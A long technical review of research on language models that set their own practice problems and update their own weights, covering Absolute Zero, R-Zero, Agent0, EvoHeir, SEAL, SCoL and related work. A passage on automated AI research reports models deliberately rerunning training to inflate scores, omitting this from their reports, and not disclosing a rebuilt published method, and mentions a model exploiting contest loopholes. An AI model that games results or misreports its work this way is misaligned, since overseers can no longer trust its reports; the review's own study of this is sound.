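In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) get the answers to practice problems by running code. Each problem consists of a short program, an input, and the output that the program returns for it, with one of the three hidden. For example, if the program returns the second-largest number in a list, the input 4, 9, 7 gives the output 7.

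- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input. Any list whose second-largest number is 7 counts as correct.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Further inputs then test the program, so memorising the examples doesn't help.

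One model plays both roles. For deduction and abduction, a round goes as follows:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system throws the problem out if the program crashes, returns nothing, gives two different outputs or uses software packages that could do damage. Otherwise the output completes the problem.
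3. The model attempts the problem several times, and Python marks each attempt.
4. Training updates the model in both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of problem, because some types are easier than others.

If the solver succeeds on a share $s$ of its attempts, the writer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

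The formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A problem the solver gets right once in eight tries receives a reward of 0.875, while one it gets right half the time receives 0.5. The learnability measure $p(1-p)$ would rank the second problem higher.

The "zero" in the title means that the training used no problems or answers collected by people. People still supplied the pretrained model, the Python checker, the three types of problem, the instructions and the reward formulas. They also supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though the team says the model could have started without it.

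The main experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, one general and one specialised in code. The tests were three sets of programming problems and six sets of maths problems, none of which the models had practised on. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, before | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General model, after self-set practice | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
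| General model, after its developer's own post-training | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Code model, before | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code model, after self-set practice | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Best rival trained on problems chosen by people | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The code model had a higher average score than every rival of its size, although several rivals trained on mathematics problems did better in mathematics. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 13.2 with 14 billion. The general model matched the version that Qwen's developer had post-trained in the ordinary way. So self-set practice replaced a lot of human work, but for that model it didn't produce better results.

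The method did less for Llama 3.1, a weaker model with 8 billion weights. Its average score rose from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on problems chosen by people raised it to 20.5. Some of the mathematics scores are also imprecise, because two of the six tests have only 30 problems each and the models attempted each problem once. On those two tests, one lucky answer adds more than three points to the score.

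Zhao and colleagues then trained the general model's solver while leaving the writer untrained. The average fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell to 43.8 when they stopped showing the writer its earlier problems, and to 43.3 when they used only deduction problems. Most of the benefit therefore came from plenty of varied problems with reliable answers. Learning which problems to set added little, which is some evidence against the idea that a system improves because it chooses its own practice.

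### When votes replace the answer key

Python can't check the answers to most questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead relies on agreement among a model's own answers. It makes two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. According to *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), each trains in turn while the other stays frozen. The method treats the Solver's most common answer to a problem as correct.

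If a share $p$ of the attempts gives the most common answer, the Challenger's main reward, in the notation of *Learning What to Practice* (2026), is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is 1 when half the attempts agree and 0 when all of them agree. The Challenger gets less reward for problems that resemble others in the same batch. People supply the pretrained model and these rules, but no problems or answers.

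Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning. A model twice the size gained 3.81 points in general reasoning after three rounds, according to Huang and colleagues. These are respectable results for a system that is never given the correct answers. The gains are possible because a model's most common answer to a question is right more often than a single answer, so training the model towards its most common answer removes occasional mistakes.

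The weakness is that the Challenger is rewarded when the Solver's answers disagree, whatever the reason. Suppose it asks how many ways five people can sit at a round table. The answer is 24, or 12 if mirror images count as the same. If half the Solver's attempts give each answer, the Challenger earns the full reward for a badly worded question, and training then treats one reading as correct and the other as a mistake. It is worse when most attempts make the same error, because training then reinforces that error.

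The Solver can also drift towards whatever answers win the vote. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues on models that trained for a long time on agreement with themselves. The models learned to ignore the question and always give the same answer, which guarantees perfect agreement.

Later systems try to make the vote a stricter test. *Beyond Uncertainty* uses several variants of the Solver and rewards the Challenger when they disagree, while *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role. Others apply the loop outside mathematics. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and reports that they match or exceed agents trained on human-written questions. A search agent can look up facts, so it doesn't have to rely only on its own answers.

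The invoice agent could practise the way Absolute Zero does. If it generated invoices from numbers it had chosen, it would have the correct entries without asking the clerk, and it could practise on hundreds of forms with swapped labels. But the forms would contain only the faults it had anticipated, which is Sutton and Javed's objection to synthetic data.

### How much of the gain comes from the tool

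*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the vote with a Python interpreter, which the solver uses for calculations, not for marking answers. The writer earns extra reward for problems on which the solver calls Python, up to four calls. The solver attempts each problem ten times, and the system keeps problems on which roughly 30% to 80% of the attempts agree. Training also gives less weight to problems with weak majorities, whose answers are more likely to be wrong. As with R-Zero, people supply the pretrained model and the rules but no problems.

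Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 49.2 to 58.2, which Xia and colleagues report as an 18% improvement. But the original model had no access to Python. When they gave it Python without training, it scored 53.2, so the tool accounts for 4 of the 9 points and the practice for 5.

Absolute Zero does worse in the same comparison. In Xia and colleagues' tests, it scored 52.6 in mathematics on this model, slightly below the untrained model with Python, so it shows no gain there over a fair baseline. It kept a lead in the wider average that includes general reasoning, 39.9 to 36.7. On the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, it beat the untrained model with Python in mathematics as well, 46.4 to 44.2.

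Xia and colleagues also tried leaving their writer untrained, with a very different result from Absolute Zero's. The mathematics average fell from 58.2 to 46.8, below the score of a model with no practice. Removing the penalty for repetitive problems also lowered it, to 47.9. One likely reason for the difference from Absolute Zero is that Python gives a correct answer to even a dull problem, whereas a vote on a bad problem can give a wrong one. Without a reliable checker, then, the choice of practice matters a great deal, and badly chosen practice can make a model less capable.

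The problems changed as the writer trained. The first-round solver's pass rate fell from 64% on the first round's problems to 58.5% on the second's and 51% on the third's, and the problems called for increasing use of Python. Xia and colleagues take this as proof that the problems became harder. Badly worded problems would also have lowered the pass rate, so it would help to know how many of the third round's problems had one correct answer.

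### Improved, or only picked as the best

A training run produces many versions of a model, and somebody has to choose which one to keep. Suppose eight versions all have a true success rate of 50%, and each takes a test of 100 questions. The highest of the eight scores will be about 57% on average, by luck alone. Choosing the version with that score looks like a gain of seven points, but it will still average 50% on new questions.

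In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in systems that set their own practice, and first found it in the choice of problems. Agent0 and R-Zero accept a problem if a handful of attempts at it give mixed results. When Yang and colleagues collected fresh attempts, 52% of the problems Agent0 had accepted and 42% of R-Zero's no longer fell in the useful range, because many had looked suitable by chance.

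They then examined the training itself in a third system, Skill Self-Play. They used only problems with verified answers and measured whether each update made the correct answers more probable. Although the problems were valid and seemed to be at the right level, 60 of the 96 updates had no effect or made the correct answers less probable. All three systems keep every update, including those that don't help.

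Yang and colleagues' remedy, HeirCommit, is an entrance exam for updates. The system freezes the updated model, compares it with the current one on questions that played no part in training or selection, and keeps it only if it does better. They give a mathematical reason for insisting on new questions. Suppose $K$ candidate models each take a test of $m$ questions, and $\sigma^2$ measures how noisy the results are. If the same test both picks and approves a winner, the probability that some candidate with no real improvement appears to gain more than $\beta$ is at most

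$$K \exp\left(-\frac{m\beta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If only the winner takes a fresh test, the factor $K$ drops out. The difference is small with two candidates but large with a hundred.

In an audit of 64 updates from each of the three systems, 47% to 77% were harmful. Of the updates that HeirCommit accepted, 13% to 16% were harmful, and it kept at least 78% of the useful ones. The formula's guarantee doesn't quite apply to these runs, because the team accepted any improvement above zero in order to keep more updates. The system also marks the new questions by consensus, so the exam can miss errors that the model makes consistently.

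### EvoHeir, the strongest successor so far

The full system, EvoHeir, trains two versions of the model in each round and tests both against the current one. The best of the three then trains on solutions from this round and earlier ones. It learns to answer problems it got wrong the way a copy of itself would if given a stored solution, and to keep answering problems it got right as before. The resulting model then takes the entrance exam.

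Yang and colleagues ran four models for ten rounds, three times each. They supplied the pretrained models, the testing rules and separate pools of questions for each stage. These are the averages over seven mathematics tests:

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Agent0 | EvoHeir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.8 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 28.1 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 36.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 19.9 | 21.7 | 23.4 | 24.9 |
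| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 43.8 | 45.1 | 46.7 | 47.2 |

EvoHeir scores highest with every model, and self-set practice helps in every case, but the gains are modest. R-Zero improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 3 points here and by 6.5 in Huang and colleagues' own tests. The tests here are different and harder, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the earlier one depended on the choice of tests. Gemma improved least, and it was the only one of the four models that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Ordinary post-training might therefore have given the other models some of the same gains.

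Removing the entrance exam hurt EvoHeir more than removing any other part the team tested. Its score on Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 31.8 to 29.8, slightly below Agent0's. The extra testing and study increased training compute by about 24%. EvoHeir still scored higher than its rivals when Yang and colleagues gave them the same additional compute, but with a fifth less compute it scored lowest, because too little was left for practice.

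A failed version of a model can still produce useful solutions. Of ten versions that were weaker than the current model, eight had produced solutions that improved the current model. This is a good reason to store experience separately from the weights, since a system can then reject a bad update without losing the solutions that version found.

### Runs that rise and then collapse

Averaged over the four models, R-Zero's mathematics score peaked in the eighth round and then slipped, while EvoHeir's was still rising in the tenth. Training can fail much more severely. Lin trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a program that worked and 0 for one that didn't. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps but was close to zero by step 200.

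That was a single run, but Lin saw the same pattern in repeated shorter runs and in a smaller Qwen model. People had chosen a fixed set of problems, so the model's choice of practice can't explain the collapse. Catastrophic forgetting in its usual form can't explain it either, because the task never changed. According to Lin, training first strengthened useful behaviors the model already had, then narrowed it to a few patterns that happened to earn reward, until it lost its general skill at writing code.

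The remedies worked only partly. Penalties for moving too far from the original weights didn't prevent the collapse. After ten successive runs, the larger model scored 20.7% with GRPO, the method behind R-Zero and Agent0, compared with 11.8% with the simpler method. But within each GRPO run, the score still fell by about 17 points from its peak. Stopping soon after the expected peak and going back to the best version raised the simpler method's final score to 22.2%.

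A developer can track a model's performance during training and stop before it collapses. A system that trains itself during deployment would have to detect the decline and stop on its own, using a test it hasn't trained on. Without such a test, it might not detect the collapse until errors appeared in its work, such as incorrect invoices.

### New ability or fewer slips

Lin's account raises a doubt about all of these gains. A model that solves a problem once in five tries can already solve it in some sense, and training may only make it succeed more often. To tell this apart from new ability, researchers compare the success rate on one attempt with the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts.

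Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems. With one attempt at each problem it scores 20% on average, but with 32 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve all ten at least once. Training then makes the model more reliable but reduces the range of problems it can solve, so that it solves six of the ten every time and never solves the other four. Its score with one attempt triples to 60%, while its score with 32 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 60%.

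Some evidence suggests that gains from practice do not extend to harder problems. Lin cites a study by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which repeated rounds of training raised models' scores on a single attempt but made their answers less varied and weakened their performance on unfamiliar problems. The models got better at easier problems rather than harder ones. In Lin's own experiments, gains on the practised problems did not carry over to a harder set, whichever training method Lin used.

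The headline results don't settle whether self-set practice lets a model solve problems it never could before. Zhao and colleagues gave their models one attempt per problem. Xia and colleagues let Agent0 try each problem 32 times on three of their tests, but they reported the average, which measures reliability. Those same attempts could show whether Agent0 can now solve problems that the original model never could.

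Transfer between subjects is the best evidence that this practice does more than improve a model in the subject it practises. Absolute Zero's code model practised only on programs, yet its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points. Models trained on programming problems written by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. But short puzzles about programs can't have taught the model much advanced mathematics, so it probably learned to work step by step and check itself, which let it use mathematics from its pretraining more effectively.

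Reliability is worth having for its own sake. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so 82% of the time, which looks like a new ability to the company that uses it.

Greater reliability could also lead to new abilities over many rounds. Once a model can use a technique reliably, it can start to solve problems that combine that technique with others, and the problem writer can set those next. AlphaZero improved this way over a very long series of games, each scored exactly by the rules. Language models haven't yet had a comparable test, since the published runs are short, the models are small and answers are often judged by a vote. The current evidence supports a limited version of the premise, that self-set practice makes small models more reliable in subjects where a computer can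 check the work.

### Models that choose how models are trained

People designed the loop in all these systems, whereas a more ambitious system would redesign it. Zitong Yang's Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), devotes a chapter to each of three ways that people still limit AI systems. The first chapter presents a way to help a model absorb facts from a small set of documents. In the second, a model uses a fixed amount of human text to generate more text for its own pretraining, without help from a stronger model. Training with and without the generated text is compared using the same amount of computation, so the benefit doesn't come just from training for longer.

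The third chapter goes further by having a language model propose changes to how another model trains, while an automatic system runs the experiments. Zitong Yang concludes that AI can search through more training methods than human researchers could try by hand. But those methods could mostly be small variations on known ones, and with so many candidates, some will look good by luck.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can invent a training method that matches a good human one. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Two models trained before that technique was published, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to find their own method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

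On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Yang and colleagues warn about this error, which the models made deliberately. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A system that directed its own training in this way would keep useless changes and record them as successes.

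Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so carrying out an idea is part of the difficulty, as well as having it.

The test is demanding. A published method is the best of many ideas, most of which failed, and few human researchers would match it in one attempt. Owen and Bye also used only one paper, and they say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. The result is good evidence that these models couldn't reliably invent training methods in autumn 2026, but weaker evidence about what models will be able to do in 2027.

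Models are much better at using existing methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly vague prompt. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents are speeding up AI research, though their performance remains uneven.

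Contests to train a small network as fast as possible show a similar division. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. Its example of a deep improvement is Muon, a new way of updating weights that human researchers developed and that cut training time by 21%. It also describes an AI system that made a piece of GPU code more than 15% faster than the best human versions. An expert said the system's strategy was similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better".

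These contests also need strict checks. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on training an image classifier quickly. According to its title, Fable led both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in the rules. Prime Intellect runs a contest in which agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting method had an accepted record of 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter checks. The agents know that a better method exists, and the latest human claim is 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect publishes the agents' notes and a record of every run, so anyone can see how many attempts it took to produce a winning score.

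## Can a model store what it learns in its own weights without damage?

Self-set practice improves general skills over thousands of problems, usually in a developer's laboratory. An agent that learned on the job would also have to store particular lessons, one after another. The invoice agent, for example, would store one supplier's swapped labels in its weights on Monday and something else on Tuesday, and would still have to read every other form correctly. Since 2025 several teams have let language models help update their own weights. The models write the training material, choose which part of the network changes or, since November 2026, write the new weight values themselves.

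### SEAL

Training a model on a short text teaches it little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on single encyclopedia passages, then asked it questions about each passage without showing it the text. It answered 33.5% correctly, up from 32.7% before training.

Their system, SEAL, has the model rewrite the material first. They call the result a self-edit, which can include settings for the training as well as text. The model learns to write good self-edits as follows:

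1. It reads a passage and lists implications of it, which can be inferences or restatements.
2. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system does this for five different lists and keeps the one whose copy scored best.
5. After 50 passages, the original model trains on the winning lists, which makes it more likely to write similar ones.

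One training process therefore runs inside another. The inner process stores a passage, and the outer one is reinforcement learning that rewards the model for lists that store it well. The team tried each list three times, so one round took 750 small training runs and about six hours on two GPUs. After two rounds, the percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
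|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the untrained model's list | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's list | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Lists helped even before the model had learned to write them well, and reinforcement learning added another seven points for single passages. SEAL's lists tended to break a passage into simple facts. Asking the model for longer lists also helped, but reinforcement learning improved on those by a similar margin, so the model learned more than just to write longer lists.

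In a second test, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. It picked from a list of ways to vary the examples, such as rotating them, and set how fast and how long to train. Of the updates it chose, 72.5% led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. The test used only eight puzzles, which the team had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

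*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system. SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings for a fixed update procedure. In the passage test, the model didn't choose the settings either. Researchers picked the passages and supplied questions with known answers for each one, which SEAL needs in order to learn. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in view.

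SEAL was also tested on a series of eight passages, with an update after each. Its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell but didn't collapse. The reward depended only on the new passage, so training didn't favor updates that preserved what SEAL had already learned.

### Rewarding a model for remembering

The damage was much worse over a longer series. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied SEAL's method to 100 passages in a row. By the end, the model answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages correctly, while a model given none of the passages got 28.2%.

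Their own system, SCoL, lets the model choose where each lesson goes. The model reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers, and the system trains small added sets of weights in those layers. The training text comes from a model that had already learned SEAL's method, so SCoL chooses only the location. The reward for passage $t$ is

$$r_t = A_t - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}(b_s - A_s)$$

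where $A_t$ is the accuracy on the new passage's questions, $b_s$ is the accuracy on passage $s$ just after the model learned it, $A_s$ is the accuracy on that passage now, and $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting counts. If the model gets 60% on the new passage and has lost an average of 10 points on the old ones, the reward is 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 1.

Every update changes the model that will make the next choice. Wang and colleagues therefore look for starting weights $\theta_0$ that give the highest expected total over the whole series:

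$$\max_{\theta_0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

In training, the model proposed ten sets of layers for each of 50 passages. The system tried them all and kept the best update, then trained the starting model to prefer the better sets. After two rounds of this, Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 new passages, with one choice for each. These are the percentages of correct answers:

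| Method | Just after each passage | On earlier passages, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL's method, in sequence | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |
| SCoL without the forgetting term | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| SCoL | 35.4 | 20.5 |

The forgetting term clearly helped. But at the end SCoL still answered questions about its 100 passages worse than the model that had never read them, so on this test the updates did more harm than good overall. The model retained almost as much when it always changed the last ten layers, which suggests that choosing which layers to change helped it absorb new passages more than keep old ones. Wang and colleagues also warn that longer training could make the model repeat the same few lists of layers.

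SCoL can also learn without questions, using the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new text. In a test of this version, the model read documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens in short segments, updating after each, and then answered a question without the document. It scored 37.0%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on one segment after another and 35.5% for a model with the whole document in its context window. The test used only 20 documents, so the 1.5-point lead over the context window means little, but the 14-point gap between the two ways of updating is large.

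### Consolidation during sleep

SCoL looks for the least harmful place in a network of fixed size. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, give each set of memories new space instead. They extend HOPE, the design whose blocks update at different speeds. When a fast block updates, it can overwrite what it held, so the model first "sleeps" to move that knowledge into the next slower block:

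1. The system works out the fast block's update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block.
3. The present model acts as a teacher. The student is the same model with the fast block already updated and the new weights in place. Only the new weights train, until the student behaves like the teacher.
4. The system applies the update and clears any extra weights that earlier sleeps added to the fast block.

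During this process the model receives no outside text. The teacher writes passages, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions and earns rewards for continuing the passages as the teacher did. All the older weights in the slower block stay the same, which protects what the model has stored in them. But the network uses more weights after every sleep. In practice these come from a reserve the developer set aside at the start, which a model that slept every night for years could use up.

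A second phase, dreaming, adapts SEAL. While the model writes training text about recent material, the system activates a randomly chosen part of the network, which brings in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the texts that look most useful for training, plus a few random ones, and rewards the model when fine-tuning a copy of it on a text improves the copy.

On SEAL's passage test, the full system scored 48.9% for single passages and 46.2% for 200 together, compared with 46.7% and 43.2% for SEAL in the same experiment. Without dreaming, it scored 35.7% and 36.2%, so most of the gain came from text the model had written for itself. The benefit of consolidation is clearer in the translation test with Manchu and Kalamang, where HOPE again kept most of what it had learned, while ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged performance in at least one of the languages. However, that test involved learning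 only two languages, and researchers decided when the model slept, how fast each block changed and what counted as an improvement.

### A model as its own teacher

A model usually handles a task better with a good example in its context window. Self-distillation trains the model to respond without the example as it would with it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to make the improvement last after the example is removed. The process is similar to how the hippocampus helps train the neocortex, and it could spare the invoice agent from looking up the same note a hundred times.

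The student receives a question $x$ and writes an answer $y$. The teacher also sees a demonstration $c$, such as an expert's answer, and at each token it supplies the probabilities it would have given. Training changes the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities and $\pi$ the teacher's. The loss reaches zero when the student answers as if it had seen the demonstration. (A variant that swaps the roles of the two sets of probabilities worked best in practice.)

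Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy someone else's wording, which can change much more than intended. Here the student trains on its own answers, and the teacher writes much as the student already does. Shenfeld and colleagues measured a distance from the original model's probabilities of 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations and 0.68 for the teacher. When shown a demonstration, the teacher chose the right software tool for every request in one test, while the original model did so for 42%.

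The team then taught a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters that happened after its training ended. These are the percentages of questions it answered correctly:

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in view | 91 | 100 |

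An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. The high score suggests that the model could both repeat the new facts and use them.

Self-distillation also worked over a short series of skills. The model learned to use tools, answer science questions and reason about medical cases, one after another, and kept each skill while it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began. The gains persisted when the model could try each problem up to 128 times, so training probably gave it some new ability as well as making it more reliable. This is stronger evidence of new ability than most studies of self-set practice provide.

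The method's success depends on how well the model learns from its context. On science questions, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still forgets some of what it knew. The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text" when the student has no text.

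In these experiments, researchers supplied an expert demonstration for every question. Shenfeld and colleagues leave for later work the problem of learning from noisy examples and user conversations. A clerk's correction might serve as a demonstration for the invoice agent, but the agent would still have to judge whether the clerk was right.

### Rehearsal

The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training. It works well, but the amount of material to replay grows as the system learns more, and a company that uses a model rarely has the model's original training data.

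The model can write examples of earlier tasks itself. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026), a frozen copy of the model writes questions and answers from short descriptions of four earlier tasks, and the model rehearses these while it learns something new. In one experiment, a model with 4 billion weights learned a text-classification task. Its average accuracy on four other tasks, none of them used for rehearsal, fell by 4.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning but rose by 1.1 points with rehearsal. It learned the new task equally well both ways.

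Cho and colleagues also let models choose two of the four tasks to rehearse, based on what they were about to learn. The model with 4 billion weights kept 95.7% of its previously correct answers when it chose the tasks, compared with 92.9% when they were chosen at random. A model with 1.7 billion weights did no better than random choice, and one with 0.6 billion did slightly worse. The ability to choose useful practice may improve with size, although the models were choosing from a list that people had written.

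Replay reduces how much a model learns of a new task when the amount of training is fixed. In a smaller experiment with 256 examples, replacing 59 of them with replay cut the worst loss on an old task from 1.6 points to 0.7, but it also cut the gain on the new task from 1.2 points to 0.5. Slower training can sometimes avoid this trade-off. In another experiment, a model trained without replay at the slowest speed tested gained 12 points on the new task and kept 97% of its correct answers on other tasks, but at 100 times that speed it lost two points on the new task and kept only 33% of those answers.

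### Changing only a few weights

A second remedy is to leave the original weights alone and train a small addition, called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, the adapter holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. SEAL and SCoL both use adapters of this kind. A company could keep a separate adapter for each customer and delete any that went wrong. Adapters are therefore a partial exception to the rule that nobody can reliably remove a lesson from the weights. Deleting the adapter no longer works once the system merges it into the main weights, as SCoL does after each passage.

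Adapters tend to forget less than full fine-tuning, but they also learn less, and a small adapter can still change how the whole network behaves. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues try to give a model plenty of space and change very little of it at a time. They replace part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots. For each token, the network reads only a few dozen slots in each of four lookups, so most slots are unrelated to any particular fact.

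Some slots help with grammar or other general matters, and changing those would do widespread damage. The method therefore looks for slots that the new material uses heavily but ordinary text rarely uses. It gives slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new material uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. The sample has 1,000 batches. A slot that appears in all of them scores zero, however often the new material uses it, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. For a slot that appears in nine batches, the second factor is about 4.6. Training then changes only the slots with the highest scores, 500 of them in the main experiment, and freezes everything else.

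Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 facts, one at a time, to models with about 1.3 billion weights. They then measured how much each model's score fell on a separate set of general questions. Full fine-tuning lowered the score by 89%, adapters by 71% and sparse memory fine-tuning by 11%, although the model trained with the sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the others.

Changing more slots, or changing them faster, teaches the model more but usually still makes it forget more. Training every slot that the new material used caused catastrophic forgetting, so the choice of slots matters a great deal. The method selects slots with a formula based on usage counts, but researchers choose the facts, so the method doesn't determine what is worth learning.

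The experiments used small models with the slots already built in. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and also reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. Its tests, like those of Lin and colleagues, mostly involve learning facts. A skill such as editing a podcast may depend on many parts of the network and be harder to fit into a few hundred slots.

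### Models that edit their own weights

All these methods calculate the change to each weight from a measure of error. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026), a model instead examines its own network and writes the changes as code. The experiments used a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights and tested it on mathematics.

At the start of a session, the model receives a report on its attempts at practice problems, including how many ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. It can then read its weights, run Python and inspect its hidden states, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It can also run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare the original and edited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds. The tools block ordinary training. In the main experiment, the system tests the finished edit once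 on reserved practice problems, and the model then decides whether to submit it.

Fan and colleagues ran eight of these sessions. The model withdrew from five and submitted an edit in three. The best edit, from the eighth session, added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. These layers condense earlier text into a running memory, and a higher bias makes that memory fade faster.

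The team tested this edit on 490 problems that no session had seen. Both versions answered each problem eight times, and accuracy rose 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%. The edit from the second session gained 4.0 points. The team had chosen the problems and the statistical test in advance, and a difference this large over nearly 4,000 answers from each version can't plausibly be luck.

But the gain seems to come mostly from finishing answers. The original model often got stuck in loops, and on one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit its 16,384-token limit. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so breaking out of loops raises the score. In another session, with a lower limit, 80% of the model's answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those it finished were correct. A memory that fades faster might help it stop repeating itself. The model probably became more reliable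 at mathematics it already knew. That is useful, but adding one number throughout the network is very different from storing a fact about a supplier.

The model chose what to inspect, what to change and whether to submit the result. Researchers supplied the tools and the practice problems, pointed out the failure and asked for an edit to reduce it. The 490 problems also came from the same collection as the practice problems, so the results on them are limited evidence about other subjects.

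Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the improvement from 4.0 to 6.6 points came from separate attempts, not from edits that built on earlier ones. Under an earlier procedure without the reserved test, the best edit gained only 1.1 points. Smaller models failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion damaged itself and withdrew its changes, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

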